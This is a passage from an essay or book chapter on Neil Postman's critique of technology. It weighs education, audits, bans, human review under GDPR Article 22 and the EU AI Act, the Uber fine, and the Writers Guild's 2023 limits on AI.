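### A curriculum for resisters

Postman gives most of the chapter to education, quoting the historian Lawrence Cremin's remark that whenever Americans need a revolution, they get a new curriculum. He thought schools taught a "meaningless hodgepodge" of subjects with no centre. To join them up, he proposed the theme of Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*, the long human effort to understand nature and our place in it. Most existing subjects could stay, but he wanted three main changes:

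1. Every teacher would teach the history of their subject. A biology class would learn what biologists used to believe as well as what they believe now. History teachers would compare different histories of the same events and ask what each historian was trying to explain.
2. Every school, from elementary school to college, would require a course in the philosophy of science. Students would learn what a theory is, what makes an experiment valid, and why scientists value statements that somebody could prove false.
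3. Every school would also teach semantics, the study of how language relates to reality. Students would learn to spot common errors, such as either-or thinking and confusing words with things.

Postman also proposed courses in the history of technology and comparative religion. He wanted schools to avoid contemporary art as far as possible because students already get plenty of it.

The plan fits his diagnosis well. A student who had taken semantics might ask what a "risk" score counts. The history of technology could help people see that somebody chose the fifteen-week course or the credit score. But Postman does not propose teaching statistics, and critics needed statistics to find most of the faults in risk scores, such as the fact that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

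Postman says there is "ample evidence" that semantics improves reading and writing, but cites none. There is some evidence for a narrower kind of teaching. Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported in 2022 that American high-school students who had six lessons in the methods of professional fact-checkers improved more at judging websites than students who had their usual classes. The study tested the same skill that the lessons taught. Postman hoped that general courses would make people sceptical of every machine they met, which is much harder to achieve and to test.

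### Six questions for a new technology

Postman later made his advice more practical. In *Building a Bridge to the 18th Century* (1999), he proposed six questions to ask about any new technology. Here they are in slightly shortened form, with answers for a welfare fraud score:

1. What problem does it solve? The benefits office overpays some people, and its investigators waste time on others who have done nothing wrong.
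2. Whose problem is it? Mostly the office's, though honest claimants would also like fewer inspections.
3. Which people and institutions might it harm most? Claimants with unusual lives or faulty records.
4. What new problems might it create? Claimants have to argue with a number, and the office has to keep checking that the number still means something.
5. Who might gain power from it? The office, and any company that supplies the software.
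6. How does it change the language? A family with an irregular income becomes "high risk".

The questions are a good way to learn that nobody needs a project, and they take an hour instead of a year, but they cannot show whether a score works. Amsterdam's officials had considered most of the questions before they launched Smart Check, and they still needed a pilot to find out that its bias had reversed.

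Civics of Technology, an American group of educators, offers five classroom questions adapted from Postman's Denver lecture, including what society gives up for a technology's benefits and who gets hurt. A class can ask these questions about a chatbot as easily as about a car. Lesson plans like this are weak evidence of Postman's practical influence, because they don't show whether pupils who answer the questions use AI any differently afterwards, or whether any school has turned down a product as a result.

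### Private resistance

The American literary scholar Alan Jacobs thinks this approach has failed. His essay in The New Atlantis, *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, groups Postman with Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Albert Borgmann, who all argued that powerful technologies come to dominate the people they should serve. Jacobs finds their critique correct but "utterly powerless" to slow technology down or change its direction. One reason he gives is that they wrote mostly in books, which few people read. The other is that most people choose whatever saves mental effort without cutting them off from their friends, and the critique offers no effective response to this.

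Jacobs turns instead to Daoism. He quotes a chapter of the *Tao Te Ching* about a village with tools that work ten or a hundred times faster than people do. The villagers leave the tools unused, without destroying or worshipping them, because they are content with how they live. The idea is attractive, but it is hard to see how it answers his own objection, since a villager can ignore the tools only because the neighbours ignore them too. A teenager who gives up social media alone loses touch with classmates.

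Jacobs's verdict may also be too gloomy. In *Standing Up to Technology*, Newport argued at the end of 2023 that the age of technopoly seemed to be ending, because people had begun to accept some tools and reject others. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16. Postman can take little credit for this law, but it suggests that governments can still refuse a popular technology.

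Horning proposed politics as the alternative to private resistance, and Postman did allow for this. Postman wrote that law and policy could help, and saw promising signs in the environmental movement, the reaction against widespread testing and "the contemplation of legal restrictions on computer technology". But he gave law and policy a couple of sentences, compared with about fourteen pages on the curriculum. He seems not to have known that France had already enacted such a restriction. Its data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of somebody's behaviour solely on automated processing.

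### Rules that people don't know about

Postman's defenders can reply that public rules also depend on people who can question machines. A survey for the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, offers some support. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of the 1,480 respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. The same share believed in a right the researchers had made up, "not to be treated by a computer".

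About 19 per cent of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them that it could not explain. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation and 39 per cent complained to nobody. Among those who did not report the decision, 31 per cent did not know they could, and 27 per cent did not know where or how. Only 15 per cent of those invited answered the survey, and all were members of a panel that regularly answers surveys, so the general public may know even less.

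But these people mostly lacked a fact or an address, which the organisation could have printed at the bottom of its letter. Education seems more important at an earlier stage, when nobody has sent a letter and a person has to suspect that an algorithm was involved before asking about it. Only 36 per cent thought an algorithm was a likely reason why somebody on a housing list was never invited to a viewing, although the regulator had taken the example from a real case.

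### Audits, appeals and bans

Later critics mostly propose rules for the institutions that use the machines, and each kind of rule has its own weakness.

An audit checks how a system treats many people, so it can find patterns that no single person would notice, but only if someone carries it out. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers who looked at 391 employers found audits from 18. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers decide whether theirs do, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it.

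Appeals bring out the details of one case, but a successful appeal may change nothing for anyone else, as Robodebt showed. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to complain.

Of these remedies, only a ban addresses Postman's question of whether to admit a technology at all. It also takes less expertise to enforce, since an inspector only has to find out whether anyone is using the technology. San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in 2019. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times. A ban also gives up the technology's benefits, which would be a serious loss for something like the reformed hospital software.

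### Article 22

European law relies most on human review as a remedy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the article applies only if there is a decision, it rests "solely" on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does. European regulators say human involvement must be meaningful, so having a clerk approve every score does not exempt a decision from the rule.

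Organisations can still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the result. The Australian official who formally makes an aged-care decision but cannot alter it would probably not count as human involvement under these rules. But a European government could run the same system if it passed a law that authorised it and protected people's rights and interests.

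The case that did most to widen Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied information to the lender. The lender had made the decision but could not explain a score it had not calculated. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Postman's terms, each company had been able to shift responsibility to a more abstract agent, and the ruling removed one way of doing so.

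On 27 February 2025, the same court ruled on secrecy in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to them. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim before a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

### The fine against Uber

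On 21 August 2026, the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. According to the regulator, it also permanently shut out drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked, and Uber had not told them enough about the automation. The regulator says Uber has since stopped.

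Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people lost income. The regulator has not published a total either.

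The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. It also reports that courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, close to 40 per cent of all GDPR fines by value. A court could yet reduce or cancel this one.

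The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when those decisions have major consequences. Postman's theory predicts that phrases like this, which make the computer the subject of the sentence, protect the people in charge, but in this case the regulator fined the company.

The case also bears on education. It began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator CNIL, dates the complaint to 2020. A Swiss digital-rights group had helped the drivers seek their data. The drivers had to question a machine, as Postman hoped people would, but they had experts to help them and a law to appeal to.

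Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which full automation is allowed. A company could then call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes, which they must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Britain has already relaxed its version, and since February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

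### The AI Act's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act adds a second rule about human review. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

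This duty is law but does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses just listed, but an amending regulation, now in force, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The date moved partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out.

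The clause about automation bias may not achieve much even then. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it puts the duty mainly on the companies that make the systems, although people also over-rely on machines because of their working conditions. Benefits staff who are given two minutes per file will defer to the system whatever the manual says. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the requirement would be difficult to enforce, and it is hard to see how an inspector would prove that someone was unaware of a bias.

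### Can human review make things worse?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He objected that people are bad at this oversight, as experiments on checking AI advice have mostly confirmed, and that the rules legitimise flawed systems. A government that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can adopt it anyway by promising that a person will make the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

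The Dutch childcare benefits system fits Green's description. Its reviewers got no explanation for a high score, so they made the process look as if humans were overseeing it but could do little to correct it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and provide evidence that its human reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

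Defenders of human review answer that Green is describing bad review, which the rules can forbid. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' July 2025 guidance, *Betere besluitvorming met AI*, says that human intervention must be more than symbolic. An earlier draft said reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and use that authority when necessary. The CAIDP, an American policy centre that commented on the draft, wants review to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable".

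This answers the legal half of Green's objection better than the practical half, because a reviewer with full authority can still miss an error. Airports slip pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners check, and a benefits office could test its reviewers the same way, with files that contain known mistakes. If the reviewers missed most of them, the office could not fairly call the process supervised. A regulator that required such tests would be asking for much the same evidence as Green does.

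Human review is easier to justify as a way to hear from the person than as a way to second-guess a score. A reviewer who reads only the records the software used will usually do no better than the software, as the research on formulas and clinicians suggests. But one who listens to the person may learn something that is not in the records, as with Meehl's professor and his broken leg. An Indiana official who had talked to Omega Young could have learned why she missed her appointment. The right to give one's point of view may therefore be the most valuable part of Article 22, and Green's evidence has little bearing on it.

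### The writers' strike

The clearest recent case of refusal came from a trade union. The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. Pay was the main issue, but the writers also wanted limits on AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike:

- Nothing that AI produces counts as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
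- A studio cannot make a writer use AI, though a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

Newport counted the writers' agreement with the studios among his signs that technopoly was ending, but it is not quite the ban he describes, because studios may still use AI and writers may still ask to. The agreement settles who decides and who gets paid, which is closer to Horning's idea of setting limits together than to Postman's idea of individual resistance. Postman's second question was whose problem a technology solves, and here it was plainly that of studios trying to cut script costs.

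The contract was weakest on training. The two sides did not agree on whether studios could use writers' scripts to train AI, and the guild only reserved the right to object later. Training by other companies turned out to matter more. After *The Atlantic* reported in November 2024 that AI developers had trained models on dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes, the guild urged the studios, which generally own the copyright, to sue. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but that December Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. The guild objected, but its contract gave it no veto.

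The contract also ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain again over limits they had already won. They had bargaining power because a strike cuts off the scripts that studios need. Benefit claimants have nothing to withhold from the office that scores them, so they depend much more on the law.
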